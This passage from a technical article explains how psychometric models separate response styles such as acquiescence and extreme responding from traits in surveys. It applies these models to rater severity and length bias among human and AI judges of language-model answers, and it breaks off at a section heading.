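If all four statements had pointed toward extraversion, the total would have risen from 14 to 18. In general, when $p$ of $n$ statements point toward the trait, adding $a$ to every response moves the average score by $a(2p-n)/n$. When three of four statements point the same way, half the bias remains.

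The responses before flipping also give a rough measure of the habit, since they average 3 without it and 4 with it. If the statements are exact opposites, an honest respondent averages 3, the midpoint, however extraverted they are, so the distance from 3 estimates acquiescence. In *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a study of Brazilian public school students, this average had a mean of 2.95 across students and a standard deviation of 0.37. The students as a group hardly leaned either way, but individual students typically leaned toward agreeing or disagreeing by about a third of a scale point.

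The cancellation works only if acquiescence adds the same amount to every response. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls this improbable, since acquiescence would have to work the same way whether or not a statement contains a negation. Also, someone whose honest response is already 5, the top of the scale, has no room to add a point.

Nieto and colleagues show that balanced keying does not cancel acquiescence when respondents replace disagreement with agreement. Their example has ten statements, half of them reversed, and a four-point scale. An introvert with an honest total of 14 already agrees with the five reversed statements, so the habit changes only the other five responses and raises the total to 24. An extravert with an honest total of 36 disagrees only with the reversed statements, so the habit changes those responses and lowers the total to 26. The difference between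 the two people shrinks from 22 points to 2.

Respondents can agree with both a statement and its opposite for reasons other than acquiescence. A careless respondent may read the first few statements and assume that the rest are worded in the same direction. Others find some wordings hard to check against what they believe about themselves. For example, an introvert needs more mental steps to verify "I am not extroverted" than "I am introverted". In the illustration by Nieto and colleagues, a careless extrovert and an extrovert who struggles with the wording give the same ten responses.

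Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas also point out that good reversed statements are hard to write and that most published scales are not balanced. People also respond differently to a reversed statement when it is near its counterpart, because they tend to search their memory for new information instead of reusing what they just recalled.

### A latent variable for agreeing

Balanced keying protects a person's total score from acquiescence, but the individual responses still contain it, which matters when researchers study how the statements correlate with each other. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* examines a personality questionnaire with equal numbers of forward and reversed statements, so the totals offset acquiescence automatically. A model of the individual responses still fitted substantially better once it included a latent variable for acquiescence.

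The random-intercept factor model is a way to include one. For respondent $i$ and statement $j$,

$$y_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j f_i + \zeta_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average response to the statement, $f_i$ is the respondent's trait, the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the statement reflects that trait, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual. The habit $\zeta_i$ shifts all of one person's responses by the same amount, much like the severity term $h_i$ in the rating equation of the first section. The researcher does not flip any responses, so $\lambda_j$ is positive for "I make friends easily" and negative for "I prefer to be alone", while $\zeta_i$ always has a weight of 1.

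The evidence for the habit comes from the covariances between statements. Suppose the trait has a variance of 1, the loadings are 0.8 and −0.8, and the habit has a variance of 0.1 and is unrelated to the trait. Two statements that point the same way then have a covariance of $0.64 + 0.1 = 0.74$. Two that point opposite ways have a covariance of $-0.64 + 0.1 = -0.54$. Without the habit, the two covariances would be equal and opposite. Their average is 0.1, the variance of the habit, and half their difference is 0.64, the part due to the trait.

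If no statements are reversed, every covariance is 0.74, so a model with no habit and loadings of 0.86 fits exactly as well as the true one. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* (2026) therefore warns that the method makes sense only for scales with reversed statements.

The model also assumes that the habit is unrelated to the trait. If extraverts agree more readily than introverts, the model can't show it. The part of the habit that correlates with extraversion ends up in the loadings, which makes statements that point toward extraversion look like better measures of it than the reversed ones.

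*Random intercept EFA of personality scales* (Aichholzer, 2014) fitted a version of this model to two personality inventories answered by a random sample of German adults. Acquiescence explained 2.8% of the variance in the NEO-FFI and 7.5% in the BFI. Aichholzer also measured how closely each inventory's loadings matched an ideal pattern in which every statement reflects only its intended trait, with 1 indicating a perfect match. Including acquiescence in the model raised the match from 0.78 to 0.84 for the NEO-FFI and from 0.73 to 0.90 for the BFI. The results may differ partly because interviewers administered the NEO-FFI face to face, while respondents completed the BFI on their own.

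A clearer set of loadings helps test a theory of personality, but it does not guarantee more accurate scores for individual people, and in simulations by Nieto and colleagues the scores did not improve. The model also cannot account for extreme or midpoint responding. Someone who prefers the end points gives higher responses when agreeing and lower ones when disagreeing, so adding a single number to all their responses cannot describe the pattern.

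### Weights for each category

To describe extreme responding, researchers model the probability of each category on the scale. This approach belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of models that relate a person's latent traits to the probabilities of their possible responses. The multidimensional nominal response model gives every respondent several latent variables and gives every category a fixed weight on each of them. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint*, list these weights for a five-point scale:

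| Category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait weight $s_k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Extremity weight $x_k$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Midpoint weight $m_k$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Write $\theta_i$ for the respondent's trait, $\eta_i$ for their extremity and $\nu_i$ for their preference for the midpoint. The probability that they choose category $k$ for statement $j$ is

$$P(y_{ij}=k) = \frac{\exp(a_j s_k\theta_i + x_k\eta_i + m_k\nu_i + c_{jk})}{\sum_{l=1}^{5}\exp(a_j s_l\theta_i + x_l\eta_i + m_l\nu_i + c_{jl})}$$

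The slope $a_j$ plays the part of a loading, and the intercepts $c_{jk}$ describe how popular each category is for that statement.

In this example, a statement has a slope of 1 and intercepts of 0, 0.92, 0.69, 0.92 and 0. For a respondent with a trait of 0.69 and no response style, the numerators for the five categories are 1, 5, 8, 20 and 16. Dividing them by their sum, 50, gives the first row of the table below. For a respondent with the same trait and an extremity of 1.39, the numerators for the two end points are four times as large, at 4 and 64. The other three stay the same, so the sum rises to 101.

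| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremity 0 | 2% | 10% | 16% | 40% | 32% | 3.9 |
| Extremity 1.39 | 4% | 5% | 8% | 20% | 63% | 4.3 |

Anyone who compared the averages would conclude that the second respondent agrees more strongly, although the model gives both the same trait.

The same effect can be described with thresholds, the trait levels at which two neighboring categories are equally likely. In this example, the threshold between 4 and 5 falls from 0.92 to −0.47 as extremity rises, so the second respondent needs much less of the trait to tick "strongly agree". Traditional models hold thresholds constant across people, as *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (2024) explains, while models of response styles let them vary.

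Researchers can separate trait from extremity by comparing choices at different points on the scale. For a statement with a slope of 1, the odds of choosing 5 over 4 are

$$\frac{P(5)}{P(4)} = \exp(\theta_i + \eta_i + c_{j5} - c_{j4})$$

These odds depend only on the sum $\theta_i + \eta_i$, so by themselves they can't distinguish a strong opinion from a liking for end points. At the other end of the scale, the trait and the habit pull in different directions:

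$$\frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = \exp(-\theta_i + \eta_i + c_{j1} - c_{j2})$$

With both sets of odds, the researcher can solve for $\theta_i$ and $\eta_i$, just as covariances between forward and reversed statements separate the trait from acquiescence. The odds of choosing 4 over 2 also help, because they depend on the trait and not on extremity. But if nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5 for every statement, there are few other choices to compare. In *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026) therefore recommend statements that range widely in how easy they are to agree with. They also recommend measuring several traits at once, because a response style should persist when the topic changes.

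Researchers usually choose the category weights before seeing the data, because otherwise the extra dimension could end up representing another aspect of the trait. They also usually constrain extremity to have the same effect on every statement, reasoning that a response style does not depend on content. This assumption doesn't hold for someone who chooses end points only when a topic matters to them.

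Meiser and colleagues applied a model of this kind to 477 people's responses to eight statements about how well they monitor and know their own minds, on a six-point scale. Adding extremity and midpoint dimensions improved the fit, and extremity had the larger effect. They could not include acquiescence because the questionnaire had no reversed statements. The corrected trait estimates moved toward the average for people with high extremity and away from it for people who favored the middle categories. The styles were only weakly related to the traits. Extremity and midpoint preference had a strong but far from perfect negative correlation, which Meiser and colleagues take as evidence of two distinct habits. Whether to model them as one dimension or two is still a research question, and *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* (2025) uses simulations to study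 it.

### A rating as a series of decisions

Item response tree models, or IRTree models, describe the same ratings in a different way. For a five-point scale, Zhang and Wang break each response into three yes-or-no decisions:

| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the midpoint? | no | no | yes | no | no |
| If not, agree? | no | no | – | yes | yes |
| If not, choose an end point? | yes | no | – | no | yes |

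The researcher treats each decision as a separate item with its own logistic model. In the simplest version, a preference for the midpoint governs the first decision, the trait governs the choice of direction, and a preference for extreme categories governs the last decision. The probability of a category is the product of the probabilities along its path through the tree. The decisions are a way of organizing the probabilities, and respondents don't have to make them in that order or consciously.

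Suppose Maya and Tom have the same trait and the same preference for the midpoint. Each chooses the midpoint 20% of the time and otherwise agrees 75% of the time. Once off the midpoint, Maya chooses an end point 20% of the time and Tom 60%, which corresponds to a difference in extremity of 1.79. Maya's probability of choosing 5 is then $0.8 \times 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, and Tom's is $0.8 \times 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The full set is:

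| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (low extremity) | 4% | 16% | 20% | 48% | 12% | 3.48 |
| Tom (high extremity) | 12% | 8% | 20% | 24% | 36% | 3.64 |

Tom is three times as likely as the other respondent to choose 5, and his average is higher. But each of them gives an agreeing answer 60% of the time, and the model attributes the whole difference between them to extremity.

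In the nominal response model, greater extremity would also change total agreement. In the earlier example, the increase that raised category 5 from 32% to 63% also raised total agreement from 72% to 83%. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, trace this to the formula's denominator, which all the categories share. When the numerators for 1 and 5 grow, every other category loses probability. A person with a fairly high trait gains far more at 5 than at 1, so total agreement rises. In the tree, extremity enters only after the direction is settled, so agreement stays the same. The two models therefore reflect different ideas of what extreme responding is, and Meiser and colleagues say that researchers have to choose between them on theoretical grounds.

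The simple tree attributes every choice of an end point to extremity, although people also tick "strongly agree" because they strongly agree. Newer trees let the trait influence that choice too. Suppose Maya's and Tom's trait doubles the odds of an end point when they agree and halves them when they disagree. Maya now chooses the end point in a third of her agreements and 11% of her disagreements, and Tom in three quarters of his agreements and 43% of his disagreements. Both still agree 60% of the time. But 90% of Maya's end-point choices are agreements, compared with 84% of Tom's, because his habit also makes many of his disagreements extreme. In the nominal model, this share does not depend on extremity.

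The data that Meiser and colleagues analyzed suggest that the trait influences these later decisions. For the statements about monitoring one's own performance, the average loading on the trait was 2.96 for agreeing or disagreeing, 2.02 for choosing a middle category and 1.32 for choosing an end point. So the trait mattered most for direction but had a considerable effect on extremity too. Meiser and colleagues caution that the loadings can also differ when something specific to a statement affects several of the decisions.

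The shape of the tree also determines what counts as a style. On a seven-point scale, Zhang and Wang first defined midpoint responding to include a preference for the two categories next to the center. Their estimates correlated at just under 0.4 with an outside measure of how often respondents chose the exact midpoint. For the same respondents, the correlation rose to 0.48 when Zhang and Wang removed the decision about the neighboring categories from the tree.

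Tree and category-weight models gave almost the same results on Meiser and colleagues' data, with trait estimates that correlated at 0.997 for one trait and 0.993 for the other. But in simulations by Schoenmakers and colleagues, the models sometimes led to very different conclusions about groups that differed in extremity.

Tree models and category-weight models also usually assume that trait and style carry the same relative weight for everyone. Debelak, Meiser and Gernand (2024) propose a test of this assumption in *Investigating heterogeneity in IRTree models for multiple response processes with score‐based partitioning*. They order respondents by a characteristic, such as age, and check whether the model's parameters change along that order. If they do, an algorithm looks for the best place to split the sample, and the researcher fits a separate model to each part.

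### Style indices and residuals

A more direct way to measure a response style is to count how often each person chooses an end point, the midpoint or the agreeing side across many unrelated questions. No single opinion could lead someone to choose end points on all of them, so a person who keeps doing so is probably answering out of habit.

Zhang and Wang used such an index for 7,570 German students who had taken a survey of more than 500 questions. The index was based on sixty of these questions, which earlier researchers had selected. All sixty used a seven-point scale, and the correlations between them averaged only 0.06 in absolute value. The students chose an end point 29% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Zhang and Wang then estimated each student's extremity from nine other statements, about confidence in learning. The estimates from the nominal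 model and the tree correlated with the index at 0.65 and 0.64, so the methods measure much the same habit, but with considerable noise or disagreement.

The questions have to be unrelated to the trait as well as to each other. If a researcher counted end points on the nine confidence statements themselves, a very confident student who chose "totally true" for the positive statements and "not at all" for the three negative ones would look like an extreme responder. Falk and Ju (2020), in *Estimation of Response Styles Using the Multidimensional Nominal Response Model*, show with real data that simple counts can mix style with substance. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a comparison between indices from unrelated questions and counts from a study's own questions. The two measures had a moderate to strong correlation for extreme responding but a low to very low one for acquiescence, so at least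 one of them measured people's habit of agreeing poorly.

Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas still recommend indices from unrelated questions, partly because they cover acquiescence, disacquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding at once. These indices make the questionnaire longer, because each needs at least five extra questions, or 10 to 14 if response styles are the subject of the study.

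Researchers can then use an index to correct other scores by regression. They predict each person's score on the questionnaire of interest from the style index and keep the residual, the part that the index does not predict. To see what this does to a correlation, let $r_{xy}$ be the correlation between two questionnaires and $r_{xs}$ and $r_{ys}$ their correlations with the index. The correlation between the residuals is

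$$r_{xy\cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}$$

If two questionnaires correlate at 0.40, and each correlates at 0.5 with the index, the corrected correlation is $(0.40-0.25)/0.75 = 0.20$. The marketing study that showed a spurious link between health consciousness and ethnocentrism found the same drop, from 0.40 to 0.20, in the correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness when it controlled for response styles. Controlling for response styles therefore also removed half of a correlation that researchers had good reason to expect.

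It is harder to tell whether the correction removed only style. The residuals are uncorrelated with the index by construction, so the regression removes everything associated with the index, including any real difference in opinion. If decisive people hold firmer views and also prefer end points, their residuals will understate how firm their views are. A trait whose true correlation with the index is 0.3 loses 9% of its variance this way. The nominal and tree models are more flexible because they can estimate a correlation between trait and style instead of setting it to zero.

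A cruder correction, called ipsatization, subtracts each person's average response from each of their responses. On a balanced questionnaire, that average mostly reflects acquiescence. If all the statements are worded in the same direction, the average mostly reflects the trait, and subtracting it removes what the researcher wanted to measure.

### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Because everyone reads the same description, differences between their ratings of it should come from how they use the scale.

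Suppose a survey asks people to rate their own sociability from 1 to 5, then use the same scale to rate Ana, who sees friends every weekend, and Ben, who talks to colleagues only when he has to. Two respondents both give themselves a 4. One rates Ana 3 and Ben 1, so she considers herself more sociable than Ana. The other rates Ana 5 and Ben 3, so he places himself between them. The researcher can replace the raw 4s with these relative positions. With two vignettes, there are five possible positions: below Ben, level with Ben, between Ben and Ana, level with Ana, and above Ana.

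Unlike an acquiescence index, this method needs no reversed statements. It can also reveal extremity, since a more extreme responder might rate Ana 5 and Ben 1 where someone else rates them 4 and 2. Researchers can also use the vignette ratings in a full statistical model, such as the 2014 model by Bolt, Lu and Kim that Meiser and colleagues cite.

Vignettes depend on two assumptions. The first is that respondents all picture the same Ana, which is doubtful if weekly visits to friends are normal in one country and rare in another. The second is that they judge Ana and themselves by the same standard. Someone who is modest about herself and generous to strangers will end up too low among the five positions, and the researcher can't tell why from the vignettes.

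The equivalent for language models would be a small fixed set of answers that every rater scores. That would show which raters are severe or avoid the ends of the scale. But if every rater gave a padded answer in the set an extra point, the raters would still agree, and the extra point would look like part of the answer's quality.

### When style can be told apart from content

The padded answer illustrates a general limit of these methods. None of them can detect a habit in the ratings unless it varies between people or the study is designed so that the habit and the content would lead to different ratings.

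The random-intercept equation shows what happens when people share a habit. Write $\bar\zeta$ for the average tendency to agree and split each person's habit into that average and their own departure from it:

$$y_{ij} = (\mu_j + \bar\zeta) + \lambda_j f_i + (\zeta_i - \bar\zeta) + e_{ij}$$

The data determine the sum in the first bracket but not its two parts. Researchers resolve the ambiguity by setting the average of each latent variable to zero, as Meiser and colleagues do, and the shared habit then becomes part of $\mu_j$. The habit then looks like a property of the statements, which seem easy to agree with. In the nominal model, a shared liking for end points similarly becomes part of the category intercepts $c_{jk}$.

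Comparing groups can reveal a response habit that members of one group share. *Clusters of cultures* cites earlier research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Researchers who surveyed only Greece would take the national average as normal. They could detect the difference by surveying all six countries, provided the survey included reversed statements or another way to distinguish acquiescence from differences of opinion.

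Reversed statements don't help when the habit points the same way as the trait. Someone who wants to appear sociable will agree with "I make friends easily" and disagree with "I prefer to be alone". If this wish $g_i$ affects each statement in proportion to its loading, the response contains

$$\lambda_j f_i + \lambda_j g_i = \lambda_j(f_i + g_i)$$

Reversing a statement changes the sign of $\lambda_j$, so it flips both parts. The model estimates only the sum $f_i + g_i$, no matter how many people respond or how much they differ in their wish to impress. To separate the two, a researcher needs outside evidence, such as a record of how often each person actually sees friends.

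For ratings of language model answers, a shared habit does more damage than in most surveys. A survey researcher usually wants to compare people, so it does little harm if a shared habit ends up in $\mu_j$, which belongs to the statement. A developer wants to compare the answers, and the corresponding term is the quality of the answer. The rating equation from the first section gives rater $i$ a taste for length $t_i$. Separating the average taste $\bar t$ from individual departures gives

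$$y_{ij} = (q_j + \bar t\,\ell_j) + h_i + (t_i - \bar t)\,\ell_j$$

Suppose three raters add 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points for every extra hundred words. Comparing them shows that the first and third each differ from the average by 0.1. The 0.5 they share is counted as apparent quality, so an answer with 200 extra words gains a full point. Regressing apparent quality on length would recover the 0.5 only if longer answers were no better on average, and they often are better. To measure the shared preference, a developer needs counterfactual pairs or a measure of quality that does not come from the same raters.

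## Whether response-style corrections work in surveys

The models in the previous section can separate response habits from opinions when their assumptions hold. Whether researchers need them depends on how much these habits distort survey results, which psychologists have debated since the 1960s.

### Is acquiescence a myth?

In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer called response styles a myth. Part of the dispute concerned the F scale, a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes in which agreement always counted as authoritarian. Critics suspected that it also measured acquiescence, people's readiness to agree. Rorer pointed out that different measures of acquiescence did not correlate with each other, although they should have if they all captured one stable habit.

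John Ray replied in 1979 with results from balanced scales. He added up each person's responses without flipping the reversed statements, so that the total reflected agreement instead of the trait. These totals had significant internal reliability, meaning that people who agreed more than average with some statements also tended to agree more with the others. The trait can't explain this, because each statement in a balanced scale of ten has four others that point the same way and five that point the opposite way. With loadings of 0.8 and −0.8, the trait alone would make the average covariance between statements slightly negative (−0.07).

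Rorer's observation can still be correct, because different measures may detect different habits. Peter Bentler and colleagues distinguished people who agree with every sentence from people who accept every characteristic as true of themselves. Someone with the second habit agrees with both "I am happy" and "I am sad" but disagrees with "I am not happy". This habit will therefore show up in a questionnaire that reverses its statements by using opposites, but not in one that reverses them by adding "not".

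### How much damage the habits do

Ray's result shows that acquiescence exists, but not that it changes the conclusions of a typical study. Hansjörg Plieninger investigated whether it does in *Mountain or Molehill*, a simulation study in which he knew the respondents' true traits because he had generated them. He simulated answers that contained acquiescence and extreme responding, analyzed them without correction, and measured the resulting bias in reliability, validity and scale scores.

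The data came from a category-weight model like the one in the previous section, with the same slope for every statement. Plieninger's code for such data, *Simulate Data From a Multidimensional Rasch Model*, by default simulates 200 respondents answering ten five-point statements, three of them reversed. Acquiescence makes categories 4 and 5 more likely for a forward statement, and 1 and 2 more likely for a reversed statement after its scores are flipped. Extreme responding makes 1 and 5 more likely for both kinds. The program draws each response at random from the resulting probabilities. The study itself covered a wide range of conditions, including different numbers of reversed statements.

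Plieninger (2018) reports in *Towards a deeper understanding of response styles through psychometrics* that bias was "small to negligible in many situations" but grew as the correlation between the trait and the response style increased.

A simpler calculation shows how acquiescence can have this effect. It assumes a scale of ten statements with loadings of 0.8 in absolute value. The habit of agreeing has a variance of 0.1, and the random noise in each response has a variance of 0.8. The researcher flips the scores on any reversed statements and then averages all ten. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, depends on how strongly the statements covary. The last two columns show the correlation a researcher would find between two unrelated traits.

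| Reversed statements | Cronbach's alpha | Score variance due to the trait | False correlation, habit unrelated to traits | False correlation, habit correlates 0.3 with each trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.90 | 78% | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.88 | 87% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.87 | 89% | 0 | 0 |

(The alpha and variance columns assume that the habit is unrelated to the trait.)

Without acquiescence, alpha would be 0.89 and the trait would account for 89% of the variance. So when no statements are reversed, acquiescence makes the questionnaire look slightly more reliable while making it a worse measure of the trait. Alpha doesn't show this problem because it counts any consistent difference between people as reliable. Reversing three statements removes 84% of the variance that acquiescence adds to the score. Balanced keying helps much less if acquiescence replaces disagreement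 with agreement, as in the example from Nieto and colleagues.

Extreme responding has a different effect because it stretches responses away from the midpoint. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be how far a person's honest scores on two unrelated traits lie from the midpoint, and let $k$ be how much the person stretches both. If $k$ is unrelated to the traits, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(kX_1, kX_2) = \bar X_1\,\bar X_2\,\operatorname{Var}(k)$$

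If the average honest score on either trait is at the midpoint, the covariance is zero, so the habit creates no false correlation. Suppose both averages are one point above the midpoint, honest scores have a variance of 0.5, and $k$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The false correlation is then only 0.07.

Real studies sometimes show larger effects. Schoenmakers and colleagues cite one in which ignoring extreme responding reduced the explained variance from 69.5% to 53.5%. In another, a correlation between gender and leadership preference disappeared when the researchers accounted for response styles.

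### Corrections for extreme responding

Wetzel, Böhnke and Rose tested three corrections in a 2016 simulation. The first was the mixed Rasch model, which sorts respondents into groups, such as people who favor the end points and people who avoid them, and estimates separate thresholds for each group. The second was a set of multidimensional models, which estimate a degree of extremity for each person. The third used residuals from a regression on a style index. Extreme responding mattered little when it was nearly uncorrelated with the trait, which left little for any method to correct.

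Brian Leventhal's 2019 simulation compared three models that treat extreme responding as a matter of degree: a tree model, the nominal response model, and a partial credit model with thresholds that vary between people. The partial credit model generally estimated the statements' parameters most accurately. This result is useful for designing a questionnaire, but it does not by itself show which model estimates individuals' traits most accurately.

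Researchers don't know real respondents' true traits, so they have to compare the estimates with other evidence. Zhang and Wang did this for a mixed partial credit model, the nominal model and a tree model. The trait estimates from these models correlated moderately with an outside measure of the trait but not with the outside measures of response style. This is good evidence that the models separated the trait from response style, at least in that sample.

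The choice of model matters more when researchers compare groups that differ in extremity. Suppose a four-point scale has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 and slopes of 1.5, the values Schoenmakers and colleagues use to show how the nominal model differs from the tree. Everyone in two countries has a trait level of 1, but extremity is 0 in country A and 1 in country B. If the nominal model is correct, people agree with a statement 90% of the time in country A and 95% of the time in country B.

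In a tree, extremity can't account for this gap, so the gap appears mainly as a higher trait estimate for country B. Judged by agreement alone, country B would appear to be about 0.35 higher, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, although the two countries are identical on the trait. If the tree is correct instead, the nominal model makes the opposite mistake. Under the nominal model, country B's extremity should make it agree more, so when the two countries agree equally often, country B gets a lower trait estimate.

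Schoenmakers and colleagues found that the two models could give drastically different estimates of a group difference, and could even lead to different conclusions about whether one existed. They found a similar discrepancy when they fitted the models to real data. These results are compatible with the near-perfect correlation between the models' trait estimates in Meiser and colleagues' sample, because two models can rank the members of one group identically and still give different estimates of how that group compares with another. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* notes that trait estimates also depend on whether researchers treat extreme and midpoint responding as one dimension or two.

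### When respondents interpret the categories differently

The nominal model usually assigns each category the same weights for everyone. Kleinbub and Seitz (2026), in *When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ*, tested what happens when this assumption is wrong. They studied faking, as when job applicants choose the responses they think an employer wants. Faking normally depends on what a statement says, so it isn't a response style in the strict sense, but the same model can describe it. Researchers ask a pilot group how desirable each possible response would look, then use the average ratings as the category weights. For some statements, the most desirable response is the midpoint rather than "strongly agree".

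Applicants don't all have the same idea of what is desirable. In a study by Ziegler that Kleinbub and Seitz cite, students pretended to apply for a psychology degree. Psychology students made themselves look less neurotic, while students of other subjects made themselves look more neurotic.

Kleinbub and Seitz simulated 500 or 1,500 respondents answering questionnaires on five traits, with six or twelve statements per trait, each rated on a seven-point scale. Faking influenced the responses either half as much as the traits did or just as much. They created three kinds of disagreement, with 3,200 datasets for each, and fitted one model that accounted for faking and one that ignored it. They judged the models by how strongly the estimated traits correlated with the true ones.

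The accuracy of the trait estimates hardly changed when individual perceptions varied randomly around the average, even with a standard deviation of 1.5 on weights that ran from 0 to 6.

Systematic disagreement about which responses were desirable did little more harm. In the most extreme condition, half of the applicants shared the average applicant's original view of what was desirable, and the rest belonged to two groups with different views. The correction became slightly less accurate, and only when faking was strong. The model that ignored faking improved because applicants no longer all distorted their responses in the same direction.

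The correction lost more accuracy when some applicants faked without regard to the statement, always shifting their answers toward strong agreement or always toward moderate agreement. The proportion of such applicants had an effect size of 0.36 on accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.01 or less for the other kinds of disagreement. Even when they made up half the sample, the correction gave better trait estimates than ignoring faking did. Kleinbub and Seitz included this condition as a stress test and did not base the proportions on observed behavior.

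The way people faked may not be the only reason these results differ. In the simulations of random and systematic disagreement, the model used weights that matched the average of the whole sample. In the stress test, it used only the weights of people who paid attention to the statements, so the average was wrong too. This is why Kleinbub and Seitz warn that a pilot group has to resemble the actual test-takers closely. The simulations also favor the correction because the same type of model was used to generate the data and to correct them.

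### When correction helps and when it removes real differences

Correcting for acquiescence can be worthwhile when acquiescence affects how well a questionnaire predicts something else. In *True or False*, a study of questionnaires on social and emotional skills, Primi and colleagues found that acquiescence weakened the predictions from scales made up only of forward statements. Scales that paired forward and reversed statements had better predictive validity and a clearer internal structure.

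The ten-statement example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the trait correlates at 0.30 with school grades. A balanced scale then correlates at 0.28 with grades, because random noise slightly weakens the correlation. With only forward statements, the correlation is 0.27 if the habit is unrelated to grades, but 0.16 if the habit correlates at −0.30 with grades.

A link between acquiescence and grades is plausible. Nieto and colleagues describe a theory that people first accept a statement automatically and then reconsider it, which takes ability and motivation. According to the theory, people who don't reconsider agree with everything.

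The improvement in this case comes from designing a better questionnaire. Fitting a more complicated model afterward may not achieve the same improvement, as Nieto and colleagues showed in simulations for individual scores.

A correction can also fit the data better without changing the results much. Wetzel and Carstensen, in *Multidimensional Modeling of Traits and Response Styles*, fitted several models to responses about facets of the Big Five personality traits. Every model that included response styles fitted better than those without them. But extreme and midpoint responding were mostly independent of the traits, and correcting for extreme responding barely changed the trait estimates. We can't assume the same for acquiescence, because it was strongly related to several traits.

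The more serious risk is that a model will count a real difference in strength of opinion as response style. Suppose two people with no response style agree with ten easy statements, but one feels more strongly and chooses "strongly agree" eight times, while the other chooses it twice. A simple tree model gives them about the same trait score and attributes the difference to style.

*Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models* uses the term "mimicry effect" for cases where the estimated response style imitates the trait. Two of the study's simulations contained no response style, so any covariance the tree estimated between trait and style was spurious. The error is more likely when responses are skewed, because most strong opinions then fall at the same end of the scale. Trees that let the trait influence end-point choices reduce the problem.

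Ignoring a response style causes the most bias when the style is correlated with the trait being measured, but that is also when a correction is most likely to remove part of the trait.

Correcting for length is similarly difficult in ratings of language model answers. A correction would be safer if length and quality were weakly correlated, but there would also be less bias to correct. When the correlation is strong, developers can test a correction by checking whether the corrected scores predict correctness better than the original scores.

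## Rater models fitted to preference ratings and AI judges

Researchers have recently begun fitting psychometric models to the scores that AI judges give and, less often, to the human ratings that train reward models. Most of this work follows mapping (a), in which the people or AI judges are the respondents. They have found large differences in how raters use a scale. Correcting for these differences makes it easier to predict the score a particular rater will give, but it hardly affects which of two answers that rater prefers.

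### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model comes from exam marking, where different examiners may mark different candidates on different tasks. It places candidates, tasks and examiners on one common scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it for ratings of how hateful social media comments are. Rater $j$ reads comment $n$ and responds to survey question $i$ by choosing a category $k$, such as "strongly agree". The model gives the log-odds of choosing category $k$ over the category just below it:

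$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \tau_k)$$

- $\theta_n$ is how hateful the comment is. For ratings of AI answers, it would be the quality of the answer.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the question. A comment has to be more hateful to score high on a question about genocide than on one about insults.
- $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, which makes every high category less likely.
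- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for the step from category $k-1$ to category $k$.

Suppose a comment has $\theta = 1$ and the other three terms are 0. Between these two categories, the rater picks the higher one 73% of the time, while a rater with a severity of 1 picks it 50% of the time. Severity shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every comment and every question, much as the habit $h_i$ in the first section's rating equation shifts every score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers can add terms for other influences on the scores.

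Adding 1 to every $\theta_n$ and every $\alpha_j$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data determine only the raters' relative severity. Sachdeva and Boudol therefore took $\theta_n$ and $\delta_i$ from a model of human ratings and held them fixed while estimating the severity of AI raters. They gave nine language models 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they labeled comments hateful more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52).

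The model can also detect problems with the scale itself. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the AI raters' thresholds were out of order. When that happens, at least one response category is never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment. The AI raters still agreed closely with each other on the violence question, so checking agreement would have missed the problem there.

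Sachdeva and Boudol test whether raters treat some kinds of text differently by subtracting one more term, $\beta_{jm}$, which adjusts rater $j$'s severity for comments about group $m$. Of the 126 terms (nine models times 14 groups), 82 differed significantly from zero. For example, every model labeled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than its overall severity would predict.

A researcher could test an AI judge for length bias in the same way, with short and long answers in place of the groups. But because $\theta_n$ comes from human ratings, the extra term would measure only the difference between the judge's length bias and that of the human raters. If both overrated long answers to the same degree, the term would be zero.

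### Severity, halo and version changes in AI judges

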